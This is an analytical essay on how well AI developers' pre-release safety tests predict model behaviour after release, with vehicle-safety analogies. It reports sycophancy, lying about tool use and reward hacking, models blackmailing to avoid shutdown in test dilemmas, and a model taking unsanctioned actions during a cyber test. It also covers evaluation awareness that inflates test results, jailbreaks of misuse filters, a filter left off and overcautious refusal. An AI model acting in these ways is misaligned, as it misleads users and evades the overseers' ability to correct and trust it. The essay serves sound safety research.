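Forecasts probably tend to be optimistic, since most of the vehicle cases and every review show this tendency, though the environmental review shows it only slightly. The size of the tendency is much less certain. NHTSA's record ranges from a brake light that achieved an eighth of its forecast benefit to reflective tape that achieved two or three times its forecast, so lowering every forecast by the same percentage would have made some less accurate.

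Choosing rules at random for later checking would give a clearer answer. *Ex Ante Costs versus Ex Post Costs* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has done this at least once, when it picked a rule on waste incinerators from 42 major rules. That evaluation covered only costs.

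## Changes to AI model behaviour before and after release

AI developers can check a safety forecast much sooner than vehicle regulators can. A new version of a chatbot may reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and its developer can then compare its responses to users with its results in pre-release tests. Most published comparisons for changes made through training come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In most of these comparisons, the company graded its own models.

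### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, was meant to make the model more helpful, but it weakened a safeguard against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the developer scores the model's responses during training on several reward signals, such as accuracy and safety, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

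| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Too little detail to reveal sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of the release process. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them one at a time would not have exposed the problem.

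A more basic weakness of the user trial was that people often like being agreed with, so a model can get better ratings because it is sycophantic. As with antilock brakes on the test track, a good result on the measured outcome did not carry over to the outcome that mattered. OpenAI went with the favourable figures over the testers' vague doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout of the GPT‑4o update began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began to withdraw the update completely, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

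No one can calculate a forecast ratio for this update because OpenAI did not publish sycophancy rates from before or after the release. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

### Conversations about mental distress

Six months later, OpenAI published figures from both tests and live traffic for a change meant as a mitigation. It had retrained GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, were at risk of suicide or self-harm, or were becoming emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal responses and rating the model's responses.

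For each of the three areas, OpenAI ran the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations and used an automated grader to check whether each response complied with the company's written definitions of good behaviour. OpenAI also estimated how much less often the new version failed to comply in live traffic. The table converts the test scores into failure rates so that they can be compared with the live-traffic estimates.

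| Area | Test failures, old version | Test failures, new version | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in live traffic | Live ÷ test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% | 0.73 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% | 1.07 |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% | 0.85 |

These ratios are better than those for most of the vehicle technologies, but they are only loosely forecast ratios because OpenAI did not present the test results as forecasts. OpenAI explains in a technical addendum that it built the newer tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests also leave more room for improvement than ordinary conversations do.

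As a third measure, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found that the new GPT-5 gave fewer undesirable responses than the older GPT-4o: 39% fewer for psychosis and mania, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than the automated ones, but the two measures use different baselines, so the automated grader wasn't necessarily too lenient. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses, which limits how precise any grading of this kind can be.

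The live estimates are uncertain because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical example, a detector checks a million messages, 100 of which show such signs. It correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about 1,000 messages. Only about 8% of the flagged messages would then show such signs.

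False alarms can make a mitigation look less effective than it is. If bad responses fall from 100 to 20, but the grader wrongly counts another 50 as bad each time, the recorded fall is from 150 to 70, or 53% instead of 80%. The recorded fall could also be too large, because OpenAI used the same definitions to train the model and to grade it. The model may have learned wording that passes the grading without being better for the user.

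Training may not explain all of the reduction measured in live traffic. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and its figure for suicide and self-harm covers a period in which it added other safeguards. It reported no control group, such as users who kept the old version over the same weeks, so the effect of the update can't be separated from changes in who was using ChatGPT and why. The figures all measure the model's responses, so they don't show whether distressed people came to less harm.

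### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Difficult test cases can show whether a model has improved, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI has since developed for forecasting that rate. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next response, and an automated grader checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations.

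This is a form of counterfactual simulation, but unlike the crash simulations it can reveal new harms, because the researchers can check what the new model writes for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found only one new kind in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They found that a replay would have revealed it before release, although they ran that check after release.

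The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Its best evidence comes from GPT-5.4, for which the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

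The table gives eight of the 20, as rates per 100,000 responses. A ratio above 1 means the model misbehaved more often than forecast.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe help involving self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
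| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases it studied, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. The forecast of a threefold increase in lying about tools was almost exactly right. The forecast for calculator hacking was a fall of about 85%, but the rate more than tripled.

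Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. These errors aren't independent, because all 20 forecasts came from the same simulation. But for prohibited content such as hate and harassment, 18 of 27 forecasts across three releases were also too low, and so too optimistic, like most of the vehicle forecasts.

A developer could correct a steady error of this kind. For harassment, the actual rate was 1.8 times the forecast for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 times for GPT-5.2. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of these would have given about 68 per 100,000, close to the actual 63. The same correction would not work for hateful content, where the actual rate was 1.9 times the forecast, then 0.6 times, then 1.6 times.

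### Better than assuming no change?

A forecaster could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues found that their simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. OpenAI stresses the result for large changes because these matter most. That comparison is a little unfair, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly where rates change, and nobody knows in advance which rates will.

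The method is more useful for predicting whether a problem will get better or worse. For prohibited content, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. For example, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in actual use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

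To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference came from the simulation and not from changes in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, partly because tools such as web search did not behave as they had in real use. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the error.

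Part of the problem is harder to fix, because there is no single true misbehaviour rate to predict. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions after release, and people use the models differently over time.

The rate for emotional reliance rose by a factor of 2.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the simulation had predicted a slight fall. This shows that a low rate in one model does not guarantee a low rate in its successor. It does not prove that the improvement from the October 2025 changes was lost, because these versions of the models reason at length before answering, while OpenAI's October figures were for its default chat model.

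OpenAI says that replaying conversations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Deaths in driverless cars are similarly hard to measure because they are rare, but it is cheaper for a developer to replay more conversations than for Waymo to drive more miles.

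Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With this public data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of pairs, against 50% for guessing.

The method is also harder to apply to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used a second model to imitate the systems' replies. When the second model had access to the original files and records, a third model could not tell the imitated sessions from real ones. But the researchers have not yet published a comparison of forecast and actual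 rates for a newly released agent.

### Evaluation awareness

Replayed conversations have another advantage over purpose-built tests, which is that models seldom recognise them as tests. Evaluation awareness can make a mitigation look effective when it has done nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% when it does not. If *a* is the share of cases in which it thinks it is being tested, then:

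measured misbehaviour = *a* × 1% + (1 − *a*) × 10%

| | Cases the model takes for tests | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Test before further training | 20% | 8.2% |
| Test after further training | 80% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary use, before and after | 5% | 9.6% |

The further training has only made the model better at recognising tests. Misbehaviour falls by two thirds on the test but stays the same in use, so the forecast ratio is zero.

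Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model whether a given record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning it writes before answering for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour, and for any discussion of how it was being overseen or graded. The table covers tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals, and for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

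| Source of the conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column overstate the problem. The model was answering a direct question and relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style wording. It may not suspect a test unprompted. The 26.8% is also unrepresentative, because one of the 15 scheming tests supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 44%. The combined rate in the other 14 was about 2%. However, the last two columns could miss some cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

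Training can increase evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on joint research with OpenAI, reports that training meant to improve a model's behaviour at least doubled its evaluation awareness. In another model, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of training. In March 2026, researchers writing for OpenAI concluded that evaluation awareness had already affected the results of some tests of model behaviour.

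In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%). The test ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the results are better evidence of the effect of training than of how the filtered product behaves.

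Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Either could produce a lower rate of misbehaviour on the same test.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

A model can learn to behave well only in the situations a test covers, even if it does not recognise that it is being tested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main test put Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

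The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test, with responses in which it did nothing wrong. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons. Finally, they replaced the dilemmas with ordinary conversations in which a person faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

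| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

On this test, the last two methods look equally good. They differed in a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, so using the 95% reduction on the main test as a forecast for the audits would have given a forecast ratio of about zero. The model trained on advice did best in the audits' overall misbehaviour category, although it was trained on less than a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas.

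Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only showing it good behaviour. In one experiment that supports this, they had Claude rewrite the advice responses used for training to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The rate of misbehaviour on the main test was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

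But reasons do not seem to be enough, because the larger set of dilemmas included them and still did not help in the audits. The advice differed from the dilemmas in both situations and responses, and the experiments do not fully separate their effects. The results suggest that reasoning carries over best when the model learns it in situations unlike those in the test.

Released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

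Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases that resemble the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Their audits are a better check than the test, but they are also simulations that Anthropic designed. The results show that the effects of some training carry over from one test to another, but not how far they carry over to ordinary use.

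### An outside review of a claim of low risk

Anthropic also makes a much broader forecast, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports this forecast with several claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour that remains. Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests of its models, and the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk of such a catastrophe "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

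METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

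Whether the low rating will apply to later models depends partly on the reason for it. If the current models are safe because of their training, some of that safety may carry over to more capable ones. If they are safe because their abilities are limited, the rating could be out of date as soon as Anthropic builds a stronger model.

METR's review is only a partial check. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. The reviewers say they made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

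The review also examines an argument, whereas the other checks compared a forecast with a measured rate. Waiting six months for results would barely distinguish a low risk of catastrophe from one ten times as high. Six months would pass without a catastrophe 99% of the time if the risk over that period were 1%, and 90% of the time if it were 10%.

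## Misuse filters and human approval of AI actions

Developers also add safeguards that leave the model itself unchanged. A misuse filter checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. An approval step makes an AI agent wait for a person's permission before it acts. As with lane warnings, the benefit depends on how much of the harm the safeguard can address and how people respond to it.

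### What a weapons filter covers

Anthropic has published tests of several versions of its filter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain that the developers first write rules separating allowed from forbidden content, and a model turns the rules into example conversations. The developers use these conversations to train one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers as they are written, so the second can stop a dangerous answer partway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

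The first version of the filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of the misuse Anthropic has found is of other kinds, including the cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and influence operations in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to attempt break-ins at about thirty organisations. Even a perfect weapons filter would not have prevented these attempts. Anthropic now also uses similar filters for cybersecurity.

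### The results from early 2025

The filter is mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. Anthropic announced that its filter had withstood thousands of hours of attacks and added only 0.38 percentage points to the share of requests refused, but these results come from two different filters.

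| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical only |
| Test | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Refused about 44% | Refused 0.38 percentage points more |

A filter that refuses 44% of ordinary requests is unusable. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also did well against a sample of the earlier attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it. The 0.38 percentage point figure is imprecise because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

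The programmer Simon Willison criticised the decision to count only universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project needs many correct answers. In an illustrative calculation, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

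That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker needs help with all of them. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps, in which case a single answer could help a lot.

### From requests blocked to harm prevented

An invented example shows why blocking 95% of test requests can prevent a much smaller share of harm. Suppose people would use an unfiltered model for 1,000 harmful projects a year, each needing one answer. The filter blocks 95% of the requests it is meant to catch, but only 400 of the projects involve such requests. Half of the people behind those 400 give up after one refusal, and the other half try up to 20 times. If every attempt has a separate 5% chance of success, a persistent user succeeds with probability:

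1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Projects prevented, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All projects are within scope and everyone tries once | 950 |
| Only 400 projects are within scope | 380 |
| Half of those 400 users try up to 20 times | 262 |
| The filter does not run on 5% of traffic | 249 |

The filter still blocks 95% of the relevant requests it checks, but it prevents only 25% of the harmful projects. Using the test result as a forecast for all misuse would give a forecast ratio of 0.26 (25/95).

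The assumption about retries could be wrong in either direction. Some users would learn from each refusal, while others would run out of ideas or lose their accounts. Counting every project equally also undervalues a weapons filter. If each project the filter covers would do ten times the harm of each other project, the same filter would prevent 54% of the harm.

### Public testing and later versions

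Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often done much worse against attackers who adapt. Anthropic therefore invited the public to attack a chemical-weapons filter for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past it on all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day test would have recorded no complete success. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

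Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company did not repair the filter during the week. But a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. It counted a weakness as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

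| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Answer checked together with request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a closer one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

There is good evidence that wrongful refusals fell, because Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic for a month. The evidence that the final system resists attacks better is weaker. If it were no better than the first, testers would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

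The result also depends on who is attacking the system. No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the third system. However, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. Thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

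Anthropic has made one numerical forecast about jailbreaks that it later checked. In 2025 it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of none in more than six months. The forecast seems to have been cautious, at least for public jailbreaks. But jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped, and it acknowledges that it may have missed others circulating in private.

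### Eleven months without the filter

The forecast also assumed that the filter was running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms its contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and the outside vendors who vetted them often did so weakly. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records of what the filter would have blocked.

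Anthropic published its February report during this period. It wrote that it would consider a filter outage that led the model to answer harmful questions worse than a period with a public universal jailbreak. It expected such events to be rare.

Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of misuse. Thezvi is more concerned that other gaps may remain undiscovered.

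Sharma and colleagues had already run into a smaller problem of this kind. One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype worked only because a software error let through some text after the filter had flagged it. A more accurate classifier would not have prevented either failure. In the benefit formula, both lower the share of occasions on which the device works and is used.

Anthropic also exempts certain approved users from the filter. This makes sense for legitimate biological research, but it requires a separate estimate of the risk from stolen or misused accounts.

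The actual effect of a misuse filter is harder to measure than that of a vehicle safety device, because police record a crash whether or not the car had the device, while a developer may learn about misuse only if its own systems detect it. Zhang and colleagues describe a newer method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Since June 2026, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so earlier counts of misuse were too low.

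The new method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude misuse that both miss.

### Approval that becomes a habit

Human approval covers more than a weapons filter does, because a person can in principle stop any harmful action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

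Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and nearly half of users have set rules that let almost any command through. As with lane warnings, a forecast that assumed everyone left the safeguard on would greatly overestimate its benefit.

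To test human approval, Anthropic had an outside company observe 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
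| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, barely more than the 937 that auto mode alone would have stopped. People might do better if they had fewer decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than developers are with their own files, because mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. That could explain why they stopped so few dangerous commands overall, but it does not readily explain why they got worse as the session went on.

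In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, a reduction of 62%. In the experiment, auto mode let through 87% fewer dangerous commands than the testers did. Treating the experiment as a forecast gives a forecast ratio of about 0.7.

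This ratio is very rough, because the outcomes differ and users chose their own mode, so careful developers may have preferred one mode over the other. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, much as crash records contain only drivers who crashed. If auto mode changed how often the safety systems flagged a session, the two percentages would not reflect the change.

Anthropic improved auto mode after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared some successful attacks against it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic had not seen. Apollo did not design the second set to beat the improved version, so a determined attacker might do better.

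### Looking for risk compensation

Some evidence shows that people give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share is more than 40%.

The increase reflects real behaviour, but it is weak evidence of risk compensation. Users may have learned from experience that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes, or they may have changed a default setting they disliked. People who were comfortable with the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, which would be a form of selective recruitment. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Some seem to have switched from approving actions in advance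 to supervising the agent as it works.

A better test would randomly give some users an additional safeguard, tell them about it, and measure whether they then checked the agent's work less or gave it riskier tasks. None of the Anthropic studies described here did this. Nobody had told the testers they were better protected, so the decline in their attention was not risk compensation. But it suggests how compensation could happen, since people who already skim requests might stop reading them if they knew an automated check was running.

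The evidence on over-reliance has a similar gap. AllMind's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* summarises Anthropic's analysis of about 1.5 million conversations. Roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort their actions. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The analysis measured potential rather than confirmed harm and did not compare people with more safeguards to people with fewer, so the increase can't show that safeguards made anyone more trusting.

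Greater use after a safeguard is introduced can also be a benefit. In business accounts, developers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This may partly reflect which developers chose auto mode, but suppose auto mode caused the whole increase. If the risk per unit of work fell by 62%, total harm would still fall by 52%, because 1.25 × 0.38 = 0.48. The extra work would offset about a sixth of the safety benefit, but users would also benefit from that work. The amount of work would have to rise to about 2.6 times its previous level to cancel the safety benefit.

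### Safeguards as a condition of release

Developers show the clearest behavioural response. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its policy allowed it to release more capable models if safeguards reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and that it hoped the filter would let it do so. When it later released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

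According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company judged that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, so it launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

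This resembles Peltzman's theory, except that a company, rather than a driver, takes more risk because it has added protection. But Anthropic made the choice openly, so a forecaster can include it in the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model causes 10 units of harm a year, a new one would cause 100 without a filter, and the filter prevents 80% of that. Releasing the new model with the filter would then cause 20 units of harm a year, which is 80 fewer than releasing it without the filter but 10 more than keeping the old model.

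The right comparison depends on what the developer would have done without the filter. Anthropic says it would have released Fable 5 later, so the extra risk the broad filter allowed lasted for weeks or months. The earlier release also benefited people working in other fields. Narrowing the filter then extended some of those benefits to patients, students and doctors, though the filter still blocks much professional biology research.

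No published measurement shows whether the filter's protection outweighs the added danger of the more capable models it helps Anthropic release. Anthropic's risk ratings are the closest substitute. In February 2026 it rated the catastrophic risk from help with known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By August, according to thezvi, it rated the biological risk low but not negligible. More capable models could explain the higher rating, but so could the discovery that the filter had been off for contractors, a risk that already existed in February.
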